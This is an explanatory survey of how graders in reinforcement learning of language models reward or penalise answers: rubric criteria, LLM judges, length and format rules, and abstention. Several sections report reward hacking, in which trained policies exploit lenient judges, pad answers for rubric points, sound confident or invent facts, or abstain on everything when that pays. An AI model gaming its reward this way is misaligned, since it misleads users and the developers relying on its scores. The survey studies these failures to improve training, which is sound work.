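Many useful questions have no single answer that a program could check. Developers instead write a list of criteria for a good response, give each a weight, and have a judge decide whether the response meets it. The reward is the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total weight:

reward = Σ w·c / Σ w

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common pitfall 0.9.

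Suppose a question asks how fast a ball dropped from 20 metres hits the ground, with gravity at 10 m/s². One response finds that the fall takes two seconds and multiplies by 10. Another uses conservation of energy, which gives √(2 × 10 × 20) = 20 m/s without calculating the time. The rubric's author had only the first method in mind.

| Criterion | Weight | Energy method | Time method |
|---|---|---|---|
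| Gives a speed of 20 m/s | 1.0 | met | met |
| Calculates how long the ball falls | 0.7 | not met | met |
| States that it ignores air resistance | 0.3 | met | not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.65** | **0.85** |

The energy response is slightly better, because it states an assumption that the other leaves out, but it gets the lower reward. Without the criterion about time, it would score 1 and the other response 0.77.

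Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, losing 0.2 can count as much as getting zero from an answer checker. If one of eight responses uses energy and the other seven are like the time response above, the energy response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if an answer checker had rejected it and accepted the other seven. Without the criterion about time, its advantage would be +2.65. Partial credit reduces the penalty only if the algorithm omits this division, which would make the advantage −0.175.

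A rubric can rank a wrong answer above a right one. In an example from *Rubrics on Trial*, three criteria count equally, and two concern style. A response that correctly answers "Canberra" but meets neither style criterion scores a third, while a wrong answer in the preferred style scores two-thirds. Better weights would prevent this, but experts do not always choose weights well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the less essential criteria, according to a panel of experts simulated by a language model.

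### A bad criterion or a bad verdict

In the example of the falling ball, the fault is in the criterion, which requires a step that the question does not need. The judge applies it correctly. But a judge can also misread a sound criterion. If the rubric had asked only for "a valid derivation of the speed", a judge that expected to see the time might still have rejected the energy method. A better judge would avoid this misreading, but it would apply the faulty criterion at least as strictly.

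Judges also add requirements of their own. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human ones on whether research reports and records of coding agents' work met given criteria, using 2,458 pairs of a criterion and a response. In some errors, the judge demanded specific wording or reasoning that the criterion did not mention. In others, it accepted a response that met only part of the criterion. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict about coding and lenient about research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern, so a developer can't assume that a judge that is lenient on one task will be lenient on another.

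### Where unfair criteria come from

Reference answers are one likely reason that rubrics penalise unforeseen good answers, because a reference is only one good answer and some of its features may be incidental. The problem is harder to avoid because references are also useful. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9% on a set of medical conversations, compared with 32.0% when the rubric writer had no references.

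*Rubricon* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model compared responses with an expert's answer and turned the flaws it found into new criteria, and warns that such criteria may penalise a valid answer simply for differing from the expert's. *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of rubrics for training, carries a similar risk. Its instructions tell the rubric writer to treat the reference answer as authoritative and to write 3 to 25 criteria that penalise, among other things, failing to match the reference's quality. The instructions also say that the reference is not content to copy, but a model has to decide which of its features are essential.

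Reading the rubric is a poor way to catch the mistakes. *Rubrics on Trial* added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked two language models which version was better. The models chose correctly in 15% to 72% of cases when they saw only the rubric text, depending on the model and the dataset, and in 65% to 91% when they compared responses that satisfied each version.

The same work proposes a direct test for unnecessary criteria. A model writes the best answer it can while violating the criterion, then edits the answer to satisfy it. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, the method leaves the criterion out. For the falling ball, the edit would add the time to the energy solution, making it longer but no more correct.

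### What different attempts reveal

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for faulty rubric criteria by comparing several attempts at the same task. It calls a criterion unfair if it fails attempts that satisfy the task's stated intent. AI agents attempt the task in different ways, and a judge records its verdict and evidence for each attempt on each criterion. When many attempts fail a criterion, another agent re-examines the evidence to decide whether the attempts or the criterion is at fault. A further agent then rewrites the faulty criteria, and the process repeats.

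The researchers tested the resulting rubrics on three models' attempts at each of 259 spreadsheet tasks. The benchmark's own checker compares cells with a reference workbook. For comparison, a language model wrote "prompt-only" rubrics after seeing only the task and the original workbook. The same judge applied both kinds of rubric.

| Outcome | Number of outputs | Prompt-only rubrics | RubricCraft rubrics |
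|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, although the benchmark's checker accepted the output | 190 | 2.6% | 0% |
| Failed, although at least 95% of the target cells were right | 331 | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Failed, although the only differences were in cells the task did not ask to change | 37 | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| Passed, although fewer than 80% of the target cells were right | 312 | 42.6% | 29.5% |

The 2.6% is only five outputs, and it is weak evidence about answers that nobody foresaw. The checker accepts a workbook only if every target cell matches the reference, so unconventional solutions are likely to be missing from those 190 outputs.

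The 37 outputs in the third row are more relevant to the question. The checker rejected all of them, even though at least one of the differences was harmless. In that case, the task was to correct a financial workbook, including any hardcoded numbers that should be formulas. A model replaced the hardcoded value 0.053 with a link to a cell that calculates the same value. The checker counted this as an error, but the output got full marks under the RubricCraft rubric, which explicitly allowed equivalent links. The prompt-only rubrics failed three of the 37, which is too few to estimate a rate.

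Most of RubricCraft's advantage was already present in its first drafts, before any unfair criteria were repaired. Its rubric writer could see how the reference workbook differed from the original, and the first drafts worked about as well for grading as the rubrics repaired using a single attempt. Attempts from three model families revealed different problems, and repairs based on them changed the rubrics for 20 tasks on which the single attempt had revealed no fault.

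AI agents audited 19 of these 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. In 11 of the 19 cases, the reference was wrong. The models' attempts had already cast doubt on these rubrics, so references in general are probably wrong much less often. Agreement between models is also fallible evidence, since one harmful repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made.

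Hasanbeig and colleagues tested grading but did not train a model on any of the rubrics. Their results show that comparing different attempts can expose bad criteria and bad references, but not how much training with those criteria and references would harm a policy's performance.

### Do judges accept too much or reject too much?

Studies of rubric judges usually find more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical prompts, GPT-5 wrongly accepted a criterion in 4.4% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 3.0%.

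These percentages are shares of all verdicts, since they and the 92.6% of verdicts that agreed add up to 100%. The false-negative rate covers only criteria that the response meets, and the model under test met few criteria. Criteria that require particular content carry 90% of the weight, and before training the model met about 28% of them. The last two columns below assume that it met 30% of all criteria.

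| Judge | Wrong acceptances, share of all verdicts | Wrong rejections, share of all verdicts | Estimated false-positive rate | Estimated false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 53% | 3% |

So if the responses meet fewer than about 40% of the criteria, the first three judges are probably more likely to reject a criterion that a response meets than to accept one that it doesn't. Wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections mainly because so many criteria are unmet.

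As with proofs, the balance shifts toward wrong rejections as the model improves. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports this from an educational AI product where real failures had become rare. Even if the judges wrongly flagged only 1% of good responses, false alarms would outnumber real problems.

But training tends to increase wrong acceptances, because the policy learns to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and examined the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit since the previous checkpoint. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Wrong acceptances are the greater danger with a weak judge, but counts from late in training may understate wrong rejections, because by then the policy has learned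 to avoid answers that get wrongly rejected.

Some training studies do not measure wrong rejections. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects, but not the reverse. Comparing judges also cannot reveal an unfair criterion. If a rubric requires the time of the fall, the stronger judge will also reject an answer that uses the energy method, and the study will count that rejection as correct.

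Accuracy is much lower on criteria that are hard to judge. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,452 verdicts on which four judges had repeatedly disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 55.65%, where guessing would give 50%. o3 scored highest, at 84.81%, but it was one of the two models that set the correct labels, so its score is probably too high.

Some errors are common to many judges, and adding more judges will not remove an error they all share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident mistakes by a different kind of grading model and gave the same cases to three language-model judges. The judges repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped much less, by 16% to 21%. They counted all mistakes, not only confident ones,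 which explains at least part of the difference.

Direct evidence that judges reject unusual methods is again anecdotal. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges without rubrics and found that 60% to 65% of the best judges' errors were accepting incorrect solutions. Among the other errors, it mentions that a judge occasionally rejected correct competition solutions for uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation, but it does not count these cases.

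### What models learn from checklists

Rubrics can provide a useful reward despite these faults. The best version of *Rubrics as Rewards* outperformed training with a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating, with a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote criteria, and of 7% on multiple-choice science questions. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which worked better than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion with fixed weights.

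*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how badly the weighted sum can fail. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts and scored the responses in two ways. "Coverage" measured how well they met HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, and "appropriateness" measured whether they met separate criteria, agreed by physicians, for getting the key decision right. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and responses became four times as long.

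For the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in other text. A short answer with a clear referral would have served the parent better, but it would have missed many of the points available for extra advice.

The study also measured this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. A model could therefore make up for omitting that advice by naming a few more relevant items.

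Length alone did not cause the decline. When the researchers halved the response limit, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness stayed at 27.1. A KL penalty of 0.04 helped only by keeping the model close to where it started, so it learned little. Having the judge score the same list of criteria as a whole raised appropriateness to 36.7, and grouping criteria so that a response had to meet every criterion in a group to earn that group's points gave 34.9. Both ways of combining the points still left appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1.

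Training with rubrics can also make answers shorter. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model of similar size on prompts with explicit instructions, using about seven expert-written criteria for each. The average response became 33% shorter, while the number that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The criteria checked whether the response followed the instructions, so the model had less to gain from adding unrequested advice. The effect also varied by subject in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where appropriateness rose by 16 points in creative and other writing.

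Even when a rubric contains the right criterion, training can teach the model to neglect it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tracked groups of criteria separately while training a chat model. The total reward kept rising, but the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell. These criteria had less weight than the ones that rewarded more content, so the policy could increase its total reward by neglecting them. The researchers then calculated an advantage for each group of criteria and averaged these with equal weight. With this change, the average score late in training on a chat benchmark rose from 67.4 to 72.5, compared with 61.8 for the untrained model.

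A rubric can work against good answers even when each criterion is reasonable on its own. A concise response may lose to a longer one because the rubric rewards each extra point separately, although no criterion forbids brevity. Favouring longer answers is different from rejecting an unusual method, and evidence that rubrics do one is only weak evidence that they do the other.

None of these training studies measured how varied the model's responses were, or whether valid approaches missing from the rubric became rarer. No published study of rubric training appears to have done so. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts, add a criterion requiring a particular method to one copy's rubric, and compare how often each copy still used other valid methods.

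## Are short answers, admissions of ignorance and refusals marked down?

Graders often mark down short answers, admissions of ignorance and refusals, but this is not always a mistake. Several newer reward models, however, penalise long correct answers rather than short ones. Graders that check only for a right answer give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. This is a mistake only when the question cannot be answered. Training on these rewards makes models less likely to admit that they cannot answer, even when the question is unanswerable.

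### Length

Many models learn partly from the scores of a reward model, which is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), people choose the longer response disproportionately often, so reward models can learn to score responses higher for being longer.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the padded correct answer to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the unpadded correct answer.

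None of the five models did. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length but usually preferred the correct answer once it was padded, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and preferred the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. A policy trained on these newer models' scores could get a higher reward for a short wrong answer than for a long correct one. Length may not explain the whole effect, though, because the small language model that wrote the padded answers may also have made them worse.

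Removing a length bias is difficult because longer answers are sometimes better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and sometimes ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered the models' overall agreement with human choices and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response. A grader that favours longer answers is therefore wrong only where the extra length adds nothing, as in Fein and colleagues' padded solutions.

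### Required formats

Answer checkers ignore length, but many require the answer to be in a particular place. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received as much reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags as for a correct answer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined such rules while training ten open base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It found that a strict format rule discouraged exploration and lowered the accuracy the models could reach, especially for models that were initially bad at following instructions.

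In the strict version, a response that missed the required format scored −1. Suppose one of eight responses is correct but has no box around its answer, while the other seven are wrong but boxed. The wrong responses score 0, so the correct one has the lowest reward in the group and gets an advantage of −2.65. Its advantage would be +2.65 if the grader had no format rule and could find the unboxed answer. The policy learns to use the box but also becomes less likely to repeat the only reasoning that reached the correct answer. For their main runs, Zeng and colleagues dropped the format reward and gave the weaker models simpler prompts.

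The box exists to make grading easier, though a response without it has arguably failed part of the task, since the prompt asked for it. A milder rule can be enough to teach the format. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) gave 1 for a correct answer between the right tags and 0 for everything else, with no separate reward for format. Its base model still learned the format quickly, because only tagged answers could earn a reward. This works only if the model already uses the tags some of the time, and this one used them often from the start.

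### Limits on long reasoning

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so some developers reward brevity. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared giving a bonus to every short response with giving it only to short responses that were correct. If a correct answer earns one point and brevity earns up to one more, the first method can give a short wrong response the same score as a long correct one. Restricting the bonus to correct responses gave higher accuracy and, less obviously, shorter responses, because the policy could then earn the bonus only by shortening its correct solutions.

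Even the better rule can penalise a sound method that needs more steps. Suppose all eight responses are correct, seven are short enough to earn the full bonus, and the eighth is too long to earn any. GRPO then penalises the eighth as heavily as if an answer checker had wrongly rejected it. This is the intended result if the designer wants the shortest solution, but a drawback of the bonus if the longer method is worth keeping for harder problems.

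A hard limit on length has a similar effect. Training programs cut off any response that reaches the limit, usually before it states an answer, so it scores zero however good its reasoning was. Zeng and colleagues found that this affected less than 5% of responses for most of their models. One exception, Mistral-7B, often reached the limit by writing gibberish in mixed languages, so a cut-off response is not necessarily a good solution left unfinished.

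Process reward models can also penalise length without any explicit rule. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with pictures and added step scores to the reward in two ways. Both made responses shorter and less accurate than ordinary GRPO did. The study attributes the shortening to the process reward model's training labels. Steps that follow a mistake rarely lead to the right answer, so most of them are labelled "wrong". The reward model therefore learned to give low scores to later steps in any solution, and a long correct solution has more of them.

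### Rules against doubt

The same project shows how a grader can end up favoring a confident style. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had a language model write about a million worked solutions for the policy to imitate, and filtered them with a judge. The judge's instructions require each solution to be "free of any elements of doubt or speculative reasoning" and list phrases to avoid, such as "more conditions are needed" and "let us assume".

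The researchers added this rule because the model that wrote the solutions had been given the correct answer, and when it could not find a derivation it sometimes wrote that it had to trust the answer, or made up an assumption that led to it. The rule removes many such fakes. But a proof by contradiction also begins with "let us assume", and "more conditions are needed" is the right response to a problem with a missing condition. A judge that follows the instructions literally would discard both. The filter only selected examples for imitation, so it did not penalise anything during reinforcement learning, but the same instructions would work as a reward without changes.

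Reward models can penalize expressions of uncertainty even without instructions to do so. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. The reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave a higher score to the one stated without doubt, although a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. Training with such a grader therefore teaches the policy to sound sure whether or not it is right.

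### When is "I don't know" correct?

A response that declines to answer can be right or wrong, depending on the request.

| Request | Best response | Is a zero for declining a false negative? |
|---|---|---|
| The dose for a dog, given an amount per kilogram but not the dog's weight | point out that the weight is missing | yes |
| A date that is on record but that the model does not know | the date | no, although a wrong date may deserve a lower score |
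| A problem that the model can solve | the solution | no |
| Help with something harmful | a refusal | yes, if the designer wants the model to refuse |

The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 35,000 questions that a model should abstain from answering, drawn from 20 datasets. Some leave out a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, have no known answer or concern events after the model's training.

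The second row of the table is different because giving "I don't know" no credit is not a false negative. "I don't know" may be the most honest thing the model can write, but it does not answer a question that has an answer. The fault, if there is one, is that the grader also gives a confident wrong date zero.

A model can usually comply with a harmful request, so the question is whether it should. If a user asks for an email that will trick people into revealing their passwords, a refusal scores zero under a rubric that awards points only for a persuasive subject line and a believable sender. Some developers score helpfulness and safety separately and add the results, in which case a zero for helpfulness is harmless as long as the total still ranks the refusal first. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on uncertainty rather than safety refusals, and a model that stops admitting ignorance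 does not necessarily become more willing to help with crimes.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that models guess like this partly because most tests reward guessing.

If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is a birthday picked at random. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a judge whose rubric gave it partial credit, but possibly less than a fair answer containing made-up facts would get.

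Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The designer chooses a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, while "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure should then abstain, because a guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A model that is 80% sure should answer, for an expected 0.2. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

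Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold, as some school exams do. Otherwise the model has no basis for setting its level of caution, and whether a cautious or a bold model scores best may depend on the hidden penalty.

The argument is about tests, where a test-taker can work out expected scores, but a policy in training changes only in response to the rollouts it samples. Suppose a GRPO group has two correct responses, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under ordinary grading (1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else), "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. If wrong answers score −1 instead, it gets +0.44. Now suppose the policy never gets the question right, and the group has seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". Ordinary grading gives every response zero, so the policy doesn't change. With the penalty, "I don't know" gets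 +2.65. Ordinary grading thus directly discourages abstention only on questions that the policy sometimes gets right. It affects questions the policy can never get right only if the habit of answering spreads to them.

### What training does to abstention

The habit of answering rather than admitting ignorance does seem to spread beyond the training problems. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on competition mathematics. Every prompt included an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. All the training problems were meant to be answerable, so this response never earned a reward.

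They then tested the models on school-style word problems that people had labelled unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 30% of them before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or below. The abstract says training can reduce such responses "by more than 80%", but this is a relative fall from rates that were already low.

The grader in this experiment made no systematic mistake. Every problem was supposed to have an answer, so "I don't know" deserved a zero. The models learned not to abstain because the training set contained no problems where abstaining was right, so a better answer checker would not have helped.

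Shi and colleagues therefore replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these from solvable problems, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague. Only "I don't know" earned a reward on the altered problems. The table shows the results after training.

| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable word problems, ordinary training | The same, with 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on GSM8K (school problems), ordinary → with 10% | Accuracy on AMC 2023 (competition problems), ordinary → with 10% |
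|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The gain is large for three of the models. The smallest learned to abstain only after training on a set with 30% unanswerable problems. Accuracy falls modestly on easy problems and more on the competition, although that test has only 40 questions, each attempted eight times.

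The remedy also causes some correct solutions to be rejected. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged 87% of them successful. Some of the other altered problems were probably still solvable, and on those the grader gives zero to a correct solution and rewards "I don't know". If altered problems make up 10% of the training set, failed alterations make up at most about 1.3% of it, so the damage should be small, though it would grow with the share of altered problems.

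Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar decline in larger models. They compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning with the models they were built from. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less often on average. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training had focused on. This result is weaker evidence about graders than it may seem, because both reasoning models learned by imitating written solutions from stronger models, not by reinforcement learning of their own.

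A second comparison in the same study better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a version after each stage of its training. The first two stages, which use example responses and human preferences, mostly improved abstention. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear-cut reward for correct answers affects how the model handles unclear questions, but they did not test this by changing the reward. The models they tested all date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may abstain at different rates.

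The models often seem to detect the problem and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning models expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can internally detect an unsolvable problem without saying so in their answer. If that is right, training only needs to teach them to act on what they already detect. That would help explain why 10% of the training data was enough for three of Shi and colleagues' models.

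### Does rewarding abstention teach needless refusal?

Models rewarded for saying "I don't know" do sometimes use it to avoid hard questions. How often they do this depends on the size of the reward and on whether they can earn any reward by trying to answer.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, provide the best evidence on the size of the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, with search results included in the prompt. They scored correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1, and varied the score for abstaining, *a*. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2, the threshold shown in the second column of the table.

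| Reward for abstaining | Confidence below which abstaining pays | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer (−1), the model almost stopped abstaining. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0 increased abstentions by 23.8 percentage points. Wrong answers fell by 20.1 points and correct ones by 3.7, so roughly five in six of the additional abstentions replaced wrong answers. Raising the reward to +0.5 added another 9.7 points of abstentions, but most of these replaced correct answers, which fell by 6.1 points while wrong ones fell by 3.6.

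That is roughly the expected result. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should make the model abstain on questions it would get right between half and three-quarters of the time, and 6.1 out of 9.7 is 63%, which is within that range. A designer who sets a high threshold accepts some needless refusals in exchange for fewer errors. That may be worthwhile in medicine, but it probably isn't in a mathematics training run, where a wrong attempt does no harm.

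Wei and colleagues also tested whether caution learned on factual questions spreads to other subjects. On GSM8K math problems, the model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. Another model was trained to imitate a set of answers, with "I don't know" as the answer to every question the original model had failed in all of 256 attempts. It abstained on 91.3% of the math problems and solved 2.4%. Imitation training therefore led to far more needless refusal than the reward did. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, because imitating short factual answers had also damaged the model's math. A version trained by imitation without any "I don't know" labels solved only 16.3% of the problems, so the cautious version had fewer correct answers to withhold.

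Shi and colleagues' results do less to rule out the objection. After training with 10% unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9% after ordinary training. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But their tests included no answerable general factual questions, and a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on the unanswerable set.

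In the worst case, a model abstains on every problem. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report this result for three small models in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. The models had to work out the price of one dish from a chain of equations, written as sentences, describing the prices of 15 dishes. In half of the problems, the researchers removed a necessary equation, so the right answer was "Unknown". After ordinary GRPO, all three models answered "Unknown" every time, which was correct only for the unanswerable half.

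The grader made no mistakes here either, and it never rewarded "Unknown" on a problem with a solution. But the answerable problems were so hard that the untrained models solved fewer than 1% of them, so "Unknown" was almost the only response that earned a reward. The share of unanswerable problems made this worse. If that share is u, a policy that always abstains earns u on average, and one that always attempts an answer earns (1 − u) times its accuracy. Always abstaining is therefore better if accuracy is below u/(1 − u). If half the problems are unanswerable, abstaining is better at any accuracy below 100%. If 10% are, as in Shi and colleagues' main experiment, the threshold is about 11%, and all four of their models averaged well above that on solvable problems.

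Making sure that the policy gets some answerable problems right can therefore prevent the collapse. Liu and colleagues first trained the models on problems with five dishes. Two of the three then learned the hard version, and the larger of these reached 99% on answerable problems and 89% on unanswerable ones. The smallest model still answered "Unknown" every time. Their other method, ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to every group of rollouts, so the policy always has a rewarded response to learn from. With ANCHOR, one model got 99% of both answerable and unanswerable problems right. The other two no longer abstained on everything, but they solved only 39% and 23% of the answerable problems.

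## Do wrong rejections lower final ability or only slow training?

Random wrong rejections mainly slow training, but most runs end before the policy can catch up, so final accuracy is usually lower too. In experiments where a grader randomly rejected 20% to 70% of correct responses, final accuracy fell by 0.3 to 13.5 percentage points. Rejections that depend on an answer's form can do almost no harm if the policy easily finds a form the grader accepts. But if the grader rejects every correct answer to a problem, the policy gets no signal from that problem, however long training lasts.

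### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a grader's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and an incorrect one earns FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference between these two averages is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Youden's index, J, is the fraction of correct responses a grader accepts minus the fraction of incorrect responses it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts incorrect responses more often. If the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, grading errors multiply the expected update by exactly J. A grader whose only mistake is randomly rejecting 20% of correct responses has a J of 0.8, so the average update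 is 80% as large as it would be with a perfect grader.

GRPO changes this factor because it divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the factor becomes J times the ratio of the true rewards' standard deviation to that of the observed rewards. For a grader without false positives, this simplifies to √(J(1 − p)/(1 − Jp)), where p is the share of the policy's responses that are correct. The table gives its value for two false-negative rates.

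| Share of responses that are correct | Strength of the signal, 20% of correct responses rejected | Strength of the signal, 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Random wrong rejections slow learning most when the policy has nearly mastered a problem. By then it writes few wrong responses, so most of the variation in its rewards comes from the grader's mistakes. Dividing by that variation shrinks the remaining real signal.

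### Rate or fate?

Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how the share of wrong responses changes during training. The share falls toward zero if J is positive, has no systematic direction if J is zero, and grows until wrong responses take over if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise should affect how fast the policy learns but not its final accuracy. If a grader's only mistakes are random wrong rejections, J = 1 − FNR, which is positive unless the grader rejects everything. In this theory, a grader that makes only these mistakes and has a positive J cannot stop the policy from eventually reaching full accuracy.

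However, the delay can be long. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. But solving their equation for a grader that rejects half of all correct responses shows that the delay grows as the target share of wrong responses gets smaller. Cutting that share from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect grader, and cutting it to 1% takes 5.5 times as many. Late in training, the share falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect grader but only 1/t with random wrong rejections.

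To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed the test verdicts. Each result averages five runs of 1,410 steps without a KL penalty.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
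| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results fit the prediction about direction, including the collapse when J is only slightly negative, but they do not show that noisy and perfect graders lead to the same final accuracy. When the tests rejected 70% of correct programs, the model gained 3.2 points instead of 8.0. Rad and colleagues do not establish what longer training would have done.

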